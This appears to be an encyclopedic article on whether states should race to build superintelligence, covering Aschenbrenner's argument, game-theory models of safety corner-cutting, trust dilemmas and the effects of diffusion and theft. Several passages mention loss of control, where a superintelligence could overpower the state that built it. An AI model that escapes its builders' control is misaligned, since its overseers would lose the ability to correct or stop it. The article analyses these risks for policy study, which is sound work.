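# Superintelligence, Arms Races and the Spread of Dual-Use Technology

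## The argument for a race and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many people who write about AI and security argue that the first state to build it would gain a commanding advantage over all others, and that this prospect pushes rival powers, above all the United States and China, into an arms race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the central idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, signed "Mateusz", dates the idea's arrival at the centre of politics to 2024. That year, two essays from the AI industry spread the case for racing, and a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

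Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is a higher bar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI takes over AI research, because each generation of systems would then help to build a better one. This is called an intelligence explosion. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that had been open for decades. AI agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues call arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. A few researchers hold that AGI already exists, but superintelligence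 remains a theoretical possibility.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A system that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to both a bank's security team and a military hacking unit. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventor to others, whether by imitation, theft, trade, publication or independent discovery. In an arms race, rivals speed up or enlarge their weapons programmes mainly in response to each other, so two states that both invest heavily in AI for economic growth are not yet in one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race needs a finishing line. A lead big enough to dominate everyone else would be one because it would end the contest, which no level of national income does.

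### The premises

Authors assemble the case for racing in different ways, but it needs at least these steps:

1. States can build superintelligence, and soon enough for governments to plan around it. The evidence consists of forecasts and of measurements of AI progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved much closer.
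2. The first state to build it gains a decisive advantage. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the evidence is indirect: mathematical models of how a lead grows, and comparison with earlier weapons.
3. Rival governments know this. What governments say, spend and forbid bears on the point, and so do simulated crises with human or AI players.
4. The advantage lasts long enough for its owner to use it. Here the record is richer: histories of secret weapons, statistics on how technologies spread, and measured gaps between AI developers.
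5. So each state hurries. This is the conclusion, and game theory can check whether it follows from the rest. Statistical studies of past arms races can check whether states have behaved that way.

The fourth step, which concerns how long a lead lasts, often goes unstated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the racing view: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or will race. The duration of a lead is not among them. It is usually left out because of a belief about AI progress that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes as part of the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems do most or all of AI research, human skill no longer limits the pace, and the state with the best systems improves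 them fastest. Its lead then grows at an accelerating rate, so that even a small initial lead becomes impossible to close. But if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, or if the runner-up can copy the leader's work, the claim that a lead will last needs separate evidence.

The doctrine also depends on the builders keeping control of what they build. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who accept its predictions about speed but doubt that the builders will keep control arrive at the opposite view, that humanity loses no matter who wins the race.

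Mateusz divides the argument differently, into four claims: a superpower could in principle gain a decisive advantage through AI; American dominance would be good for the United States; the United States can achieve it in present conditions and in a reasonable time; and trying is still the best bet after rivals have reacted. The first three give no reason to race without the fourth. Advocates mostly defend the fourth and treat the others as background.

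### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this standard is relative, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A state can therefore be the first to have an extremely destructive weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

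Mateusz argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough to impose one's will on it. His examples are the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. The examples are weaker than they look, since India could quickly take North Sentinel if it wanted to and accepted the deaths. They do support the narrower point that imposing one's will with tolerable losses takes a larger lead than winning battles does, and tolerable losses are what advocates of racing normally have in mind.

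Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because if the gains were gradual, other states could keep up through their own projects, or see the danger coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a related point in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably give a decisive advantage, particularly if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

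The disagreement is over whether the advantage comes from crossing a threshold or from having a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a ladder of capability levels. Racing advocates seem to assume that a state at some level would dominate every state below it, including a rival one level down. If so, a lead of weeks could be decisive. But a state at level 30 may dominate one at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. A state would then need a large lead, and would have to hold it while rivals steal, copy or sabotage its work.

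### Aschenbrenner's case for getting there first

The clearest statement of the pro-racing view is Situational Awareness, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argues that the democracies, led by the United States, must reach superintelligence before China does, and he focuses throughout on the length of the lead.

Aschenbrenner begins with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. He expects superintelligent researchers to achieve a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead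 of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq, and he says a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks it would be enough even against nuclear weapons, because the leading side could find submarines with better sensors, disable launchers with swarms of tiny drones, and deploy thousands of interceptors. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough.

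He thinks the United States might not have such a lead, because China could build power stations and data centres faster and could steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, whose security he considers so poor that infiltration is trivial. He also values a lead for safety, since a government two years ahead could spend some of that time making sure its systems stay under control, while one only two months ahead would rush. He dismisses a treaty as an alternative. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas a few secret months of AI development might bring total victory. He wants the United States to pull clearly ahead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

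Much of this argument is consistent, but the part about theft weakens the part about dominance. If China can steal the algorithms or the finished system, an American lead does not last, and racing harder mostly speeds up both sides. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and makes the whole plan conditional on securing the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also requires China to watch its rival approach a decisive advantage without attacking, and then requires Washington to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner himself expects enormous incentives to strike first. His remedy is a bigger lead, but that is also what is most likely to frighten a rival into striking. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and they doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence at all.

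### The security dilemma and two kinds of game

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such options, because much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever its intentions, that navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. Even a government that means no harm today cannot bind its successors.

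For Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive that harm can wait to see what its rival does, while one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The claim of a decisive advantage is therefore central to the case for racing, because no state can safely wait if losing means domination. Even if the claim is false, it creates the same pressure to race if governments believe it.

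Game theory describes such situations by listing each player's choices and what each combination is worth to each player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes it stable, even when the outcome is bad for everybody.

Suppose two students must hand in a joint report with two sections, one each. Writing a section takes an evening, which each student values at 3 points. Whether each of them writes a section then depends on how the teacher marks the report.

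| | Each finished section earns both students 2 points | A complete report earns both 4 points, half a report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both write | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one writes | Writer −1, partner 2 | Writer −3, partner 0 |
| Neither writes | 0 each | 0 each |

Under the first marking scheme the students are in a prisoner's dilemma. You do better by resting whether your partner writes (2 against 1) or rests (0 against −1). Both students therefore rest and get 0, although each would get 1 if both wrote. The second scheme produces a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. You now do better by doing whatever your partner does, so there are two equilibria, and both students prefer the one with a finished report. They may still fail to reach it, because writing alone is the worst outcome for either student. The textbook *Making Good Choices* also introduces the stag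 hunt with group work that needs everyone's effort.

The two games need different solutions. In the coordination game, trustworthy evidence that the partner is writing is enough. Such evidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains by exploiting a partner who writes. Either someone has to change the payoffs, or the players have to meet repeatedly so that each can punish the other later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. The players did not settle into constant defection, even though that is the game's equilibrium.

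W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives arms races as a standard example of the prisoner's dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The choice between the two games matters a good deal in the debate over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the critics' claim that each state gains by breaking a moratorium even if all would be better off keeping it, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman hold instead that informed states face a trust dilemma.

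### Three lags, and two kinds of follower

"How long does the lead last?" has at least three answers for any one technology, because a lead can mean three things.

The knowledge lag is the time until rivals learn that something can be done. A public test or a well-placed spy can end it in a day. This helps followers, who no longer risk their money on a project that may be impossible.

The first-copy lag is the time between one state's first working version and a rival's. For AI, theft could make it very short. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a thief who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand the best-resourced states. They report a general estimate that AI companies reach level two or three. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs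 of someone else's. Some argue that followers would still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody writes down. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese laboratories already have the engineering skill for large training runs, and that the algorithmic recipe they lack could be explained in an hour's telephone call.

The fielding lag is the time between one state's use of a technology at scale and a rival's. It can be much longer than the first-copy lag, and the second state to build the technology may even be the first to field it. A stolen model needs chips and electricity before it can do the work of a million engineers. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that a new weapon design still has to go through procurement and production. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case the state that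 built it first could lose to one that put it to use faster.

Arguments about racing often shift between different lags. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War concerns weapons in the hands of troops, so it depends on a long fielding lag. He also suggests that a few months could decide everything, which assumes that the first superintelligent systems would be enough by themselves, perhaps by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking before anyone has built a new weapon. This second argument requires only a short first-copy lag, but it makes a much stronger assumption about what software can do alone.

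The lag also depends on which rival is measured. World domination requires a lead over the strongest rival, so a second state close behind is enough to prevent it. The lag before everyone else catches up matters for a separate danger that Aschenbrenner also raises, which is that North Korea or a terrorist group could obtain the means of mass killing. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so this lag may be finite too. The two lags can differ enormously. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, but most states have never had one.

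## Game-theory models of the decision to race

A state that expects its lead to be short might hurry because it has little time to spare, or it might see less reason to race because a short lead is worth less. Game-theory models can show which assumptions lead to which conclusion, but not whether those assumptions are true, and most of the numbers in the models are illustrative.

### Cutting corners to finish first

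*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

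Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. By going just below it, the follower wins and gets a payoff of about s − Δ, which is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

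s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it chose a level above Δ/e, the follower would drop enough precautions to overtake it.

A team that dropped every precaution would gain 1 point. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 0.8 points ahead can be completely safe. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance. Teams that are exactly level take no precautions.

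Armstrong and colleagues then assign the capabilities at random and calculate the overall risk under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
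| Enmity 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes outcomes worse in every column of the table. Adding teams does too, except in a case outside the table's range, where capabilities differ widely and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

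Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because that knowledge can make them less careful. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

The model leaves out the decision whether to race, which is mostly what this debate is about. Every team races, and none can agree with the others to slow down. The model also caps e at 1, the value at which a team considers a disaster no worse than a hated rival's victory. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would not accept that ranking.

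### A choice between caution and speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice of pace directly. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One country will develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

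In this example, A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 1. If both countries are cautious, each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If both accelerate, each expects 7 − 1 = 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2, and the cautious country expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 4.8. The right-hand column shows the same calculations with B = 6.

| | B = 4 | B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
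| Both cautious | 7 each | 8 each |
| Only one accelerates | Accelerator 7.2, cautious country 4.8 | Accelerator 7.8, cautious country 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 7 each |

When B is 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (7.2 versus 7) or accelerates (6 versus 4.8), so both accelerate and get 6, although both would get 7 if both were cautious. When B is 6, they are in a coordination game. Each does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious (8 versus 7.8) or accelerates (7 versus 6.2).

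Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is below c. In the example, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8 as B rises from 4 to 6, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game at B = 5.

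Diffusion affects the model through B. The more cheaply and quickly the second country can copy, buy or steal what the first one built, the closer B comes to A. In the example, this alone makes mutual caution stable, without either country trusting the other more or fearing an accident more. If B rose above A, so that a country did better by letting its rival go first, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues mention such a second-mover advantage as plausible but leave it out of their main analysis.

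In this model a country always does best to accelerate if its rival is accelerating, because the model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second to accelerate adds no danger. If the second country's acceleration instead raised c by more than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.2 in the first example, that country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated.

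Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, argues that this possibility gets too little attention. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing is in their interest. She pictures cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. A city cannot learn whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers by watching other cities pull. The distinction matters because people cite the race to justify putting others at risk and giving up on agreements with rivals they presume are committed to winning. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. Her argument is about logic and does not show how large the danger is, so a government that thinks its own haste adds little risk could accept it and still accelerate.

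### Playing more than once

Countries do not choose a pace once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round it fails to arrive with probability p. Meanwhile the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have: C each if both are cautious, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. One way to keep the peace is a "grim trigger". Both countries stay cautious, but if either ever accelerates, both accelerate for good. After some rearranging, the condition for this to work is

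c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a player loses by cheating, which is the shared harm from the resulting race plus any difference in interim returns over the remaining rounds. The right side is what the player gains, which is a one-round head start and one round of extra income. The head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round.

If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the first set of numbers, which gives a prisoner's dilemma when countries choose only once, it becomes 1 > 1.2(1 − p). This holds unless AGI has more than an 83% chance of arriving within the round. A round is effectively the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. So even countries with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs can hold back if each can detect the other's speed-up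 soon enough. Secrecy makes this harder because it lengthens the rounds.

Interim income can undermine this if two accelerating countries earn more per round than two cautious ones, because the shortfall adds up over a long wait. With p = 0.9, a shortfall of only 0.2 per round counts for 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 in the condition, which outweighs the shared cost of 1. Abraham and colleagues stress the case in which cautious countries earn more in the interim, but the opposite seems at least as likely for a technology that companies sell at every stage of its development.

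### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make it a trust dilemma, or coordination game. If superintelligence could overpower any army, it could also overpower the state that built it. A leap in capability fast enough to leave rivals behind would also leave very little time to learn to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country. Racing could also provoke a war. They conclude that an informed state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than win the race, and would race only because it feared that others would.

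They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Its expected payoff is 10q if it holds back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a government should hold back even if it is 85% sure that its rival will race.

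Restraint requires much more trust in RAND's coordination game. With B = 6, by the same calculation, a country should stay cautious only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will. In general, the confidence it needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. At B = 8 the figure is 40%. So diffusion keeps lowering the trust that restraint requires, even well after the game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. Some trust dilemmas are nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma, so the classification alone is not very informative.

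Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman put this payoff at a fifth of the value of mutual restraint. A government that was confident of controlling its system and welcomed the prospect of dominating its rivals would value racing alone above mutual restraint, and would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

They also give an example in which self-interest favours building. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds. Restraint is better only if an agreement and inspections can reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10%, so their case depends heavily on whether states can verify each other's compliance.

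### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines the unequal rivals of the Oxford model with the option of holding back. Its authors want to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's self-interest. (Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition.) A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause, and four variables decide what they do:

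- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what the loser forgoes when its rival wins safely. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1. It can be far above 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines in the equations how often luck overturns a lead.

In the model, a state that races is more likely to win than one that pauses, but its victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and its victory carries no such risk. "Pause" is therefore a misleading word, since the choice is closer to one between careful and hasty development than between a ban and a race.

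The 15% figure has little support. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and an earlier survey in which respondents gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Neither survey gives a figure of 15%, and the cited results don't measure how much riskier it is to race than to go slowly, which the model requires.

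Different values of the variables lead to four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even against a racing rival if C is above |
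|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a mutual pause is possible once both governments think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A smaller winner's advantage lowers that threshold, and so does more uncertainty, because neither state can then be sure that a sprint would bring victory. Only the right-hand column covers the case Grace describes, in which a selfish racer should stop whatever the others do, and for that losing control would have to be much worse.

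A less obvious effect of the capability gap is that it can lead the laggard alone to race. With the other values in the top row unchanged, a lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. A mutual pause now requires C to be above 3.6, because the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning a slow race and so needs a higher C to pause. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, only the laggard races. This raises its chance of winning to 38%, and the overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6%.

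Two evenly matched states at C = 2 are in the Trust world, so the risk is zero if they coordinate and 15% if they don't. In this model, parity makes the best outcome easier to reach but also makes the worst one more likely. Whether parity helps depends on how well the two governments can deal with each other.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add the luck involved in real research. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. If the race is not decisive, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states take more care. Decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous, and the conclusion about secrecy changes as well.

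Learning a rival's capability can lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, the second effect outweighs the first, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. In their main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when a performance lead of 0.1, one tenth of what a state would gain by dropping all its precautions, gives about a 65% chance of winning.

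Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival. It led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues choose one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

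*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how racing depends on what companies know about a rival's actions, rather than its capabilities. In its model, two companies do research that raises the risk of a disaster that would end both, and each can stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither continues past the point where the risk would be too high even if its rival stood still. They may stop sooner, but at least one goes as far as a company without competition would. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing. The same happens if each company thinks it likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

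In this model, better monitoring can tempt each company, at middling levels of trust, to wait for proof that the other has stopped when it would otherwise have stopped first. With fast enough detection, stopping becomes self-enforcing again.

Secrecy about capabilities can make a race less intense, but restraint is hard to sustain when rivals can't check whether the others are also holding back. Governments may not be able to reveal their conduct while hiding their capabilities, because an inspector who checks whether a laboratory has stopped training larger models will probably also learn how good its models are.

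### Two opposite effects of diffusion

In the RAND model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, diffusion weakens the motive to race because it shrinks the winner's prize. But it also makes rivals more evenly matched, which is when they abandon precautions in the Oxford model. The most detailed warning about this second effect is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, from 2017, when leading AI companies still published much of their research. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the last stage of the race will be closer.

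Bostrom gives two reasons why a close race is dangerous. Suppose a developer has a working system and needs six more months to make it controllable. With a large lead it can take the time, but in a close race the delay would let someone less careful win. Or suppose a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the handicap for a while, but one with rivals close behind could not. A larger field is also more likely to include someone reckless, and it makes agreements harder. On the other side, Bostrom expects openness to make it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, which is the danger that supposedly makes the race worth winning.

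In the Oxford formula, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in this sense can be high either because the states hate each other or because losing would badly damage the loser's security. Diffusion can reduce that damage. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.5. If diffusion halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, safety falls to 0.25. If it halves both, safety stays at 0.5. If it halves the lead and cuts enmity to a quarter, safety can rise to 1, the maximum. Diffusion therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

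The timing of diffusion affects which of these happens. Copying methods during the race mainly shrinks the leader's advantage, while being able to copy the finished system soon afterwards mainly lowers the stakes, because coming second does less harm. A state that expects to copy the winner's system within months has little reason to rush. In practice, the same spies, publications and departing employees may spread both the methods and the finished system, so a government cannot easily choose only the kind of diffusion that reduces the pressure to race.

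The effect of diffusion also depends on whether governments think dominance comes from crossing a threshold or from having a large lead. If they think a threshold is enough, the stakes remain enormous however small the lead becomes. Diffusion then narrows the gap without lowering the stakes, which is the most dangerous combination in these models. If dominance requires a large lead, a close follower is fairly safe, so diffusion lowers the stakes as it narrows the gap.

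Whether a small gap between rivals is more dangerous than a wide one depends on how bitter the rivalry is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned to manage the risks. If the rivalry is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this line of work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk between moderate rivals but raises it between bitter ones. The result for bitter rivals fits the Subversion world, in which a state far behind gambles because it expects to lose otherwise.

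*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

Complete and instant sharing, by contrast, could remove the incentive to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories that each decide how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. If all three publish every finding immediately, none can get ahead. Speed then no longer helps a laboratory win the prize, and each has to take into account all the danger that its research adds. In Gan's scenario, they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The risky period lasts 69 months, compared with 18 in a race, and the chance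 of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

This does not contradict Bostrom, who means sharing that leaves some advantages in private hands. Gan notes that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, laboratories withhold some research, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, read them too. Diffusion between hostile states is nearly always delayed and partial, and often happens through theft, so it is more likely to make the race closer than to end it.

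### Unitary states, known payoffs and a finish line

Most of these models treat each state or company as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. If companies set the pace instead, a government that promises caution may be unable to keep its promise. In Gan's scenario, laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research when two compete, 50% when three compete, and 95%, the model's maximum, when four compete. Several laboratories in one country could therefore race hard even without a foreign rival, and an agreement between two governments would have to bind all the laboratories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds that politicians facing an election may prefer a quick success to their country's long-term interest.

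The RAND model also assumes that both sides have the same view of the payoffs. In the earlier coordination game with B = 6, accelerating gains a country 0.8 and the shared cost is 1. If one government puts the cost at 0.5 instead, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. The other government still believes the cost is 1, but once it expects its rival to accelerate, its best reply is to do the same. One sceptical government is enough to start the race, so evidence of danger has to convince both governments, and each has to know that the other is convinced. Similarly, if one government accelerates because it believes in a decisive advantage, the other has a reason to accelerate even if it thinks that belief is wrong.

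The assumption that matters most for the length of a lead is that the race has a finish line. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of RAND, the contest ends when one side wins. In reality, the loser may go on to build its own system, perhaps with less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case where the loser's precautions affect the risk. Each state's own caution then protects it less, so both invest less in safety and the danger rises.

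*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two companies earn profits that grow with their own capability and shrink with their rival's. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily in the background, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable company is ahead of that knowledge. The paper studies equilibria in which each company responds only to the current state of play. If the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is moderate, both racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are equilibria. If it is high, only keeping pace is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

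In the cautious equilibrium, a company that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader may stop and wait for its rival or for safety research. Catching up is harmless in itself, because only the leader's capability creates danger. Once the two are level, they pause together if they are slightly ahead of what is safe. Copying the leader would only bring them level sooner. Secrecy, however, is harmful, as in the repeated RAND game, because a company that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

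Without a finish line, the value of being first is also no longer a single number. A and B in the RAND model are supposed to sum up everything that follows from coming first or second, including how soon the second country adopts the technology. The models of the decision to race take the difference between them as given, but it depends on what happens after one country gets ahead. If an early lead tends to grow, A − B is huge and the countries will have very little trust in each other, whereas the difference may be too small to justify much risk if the follower usually catches up.

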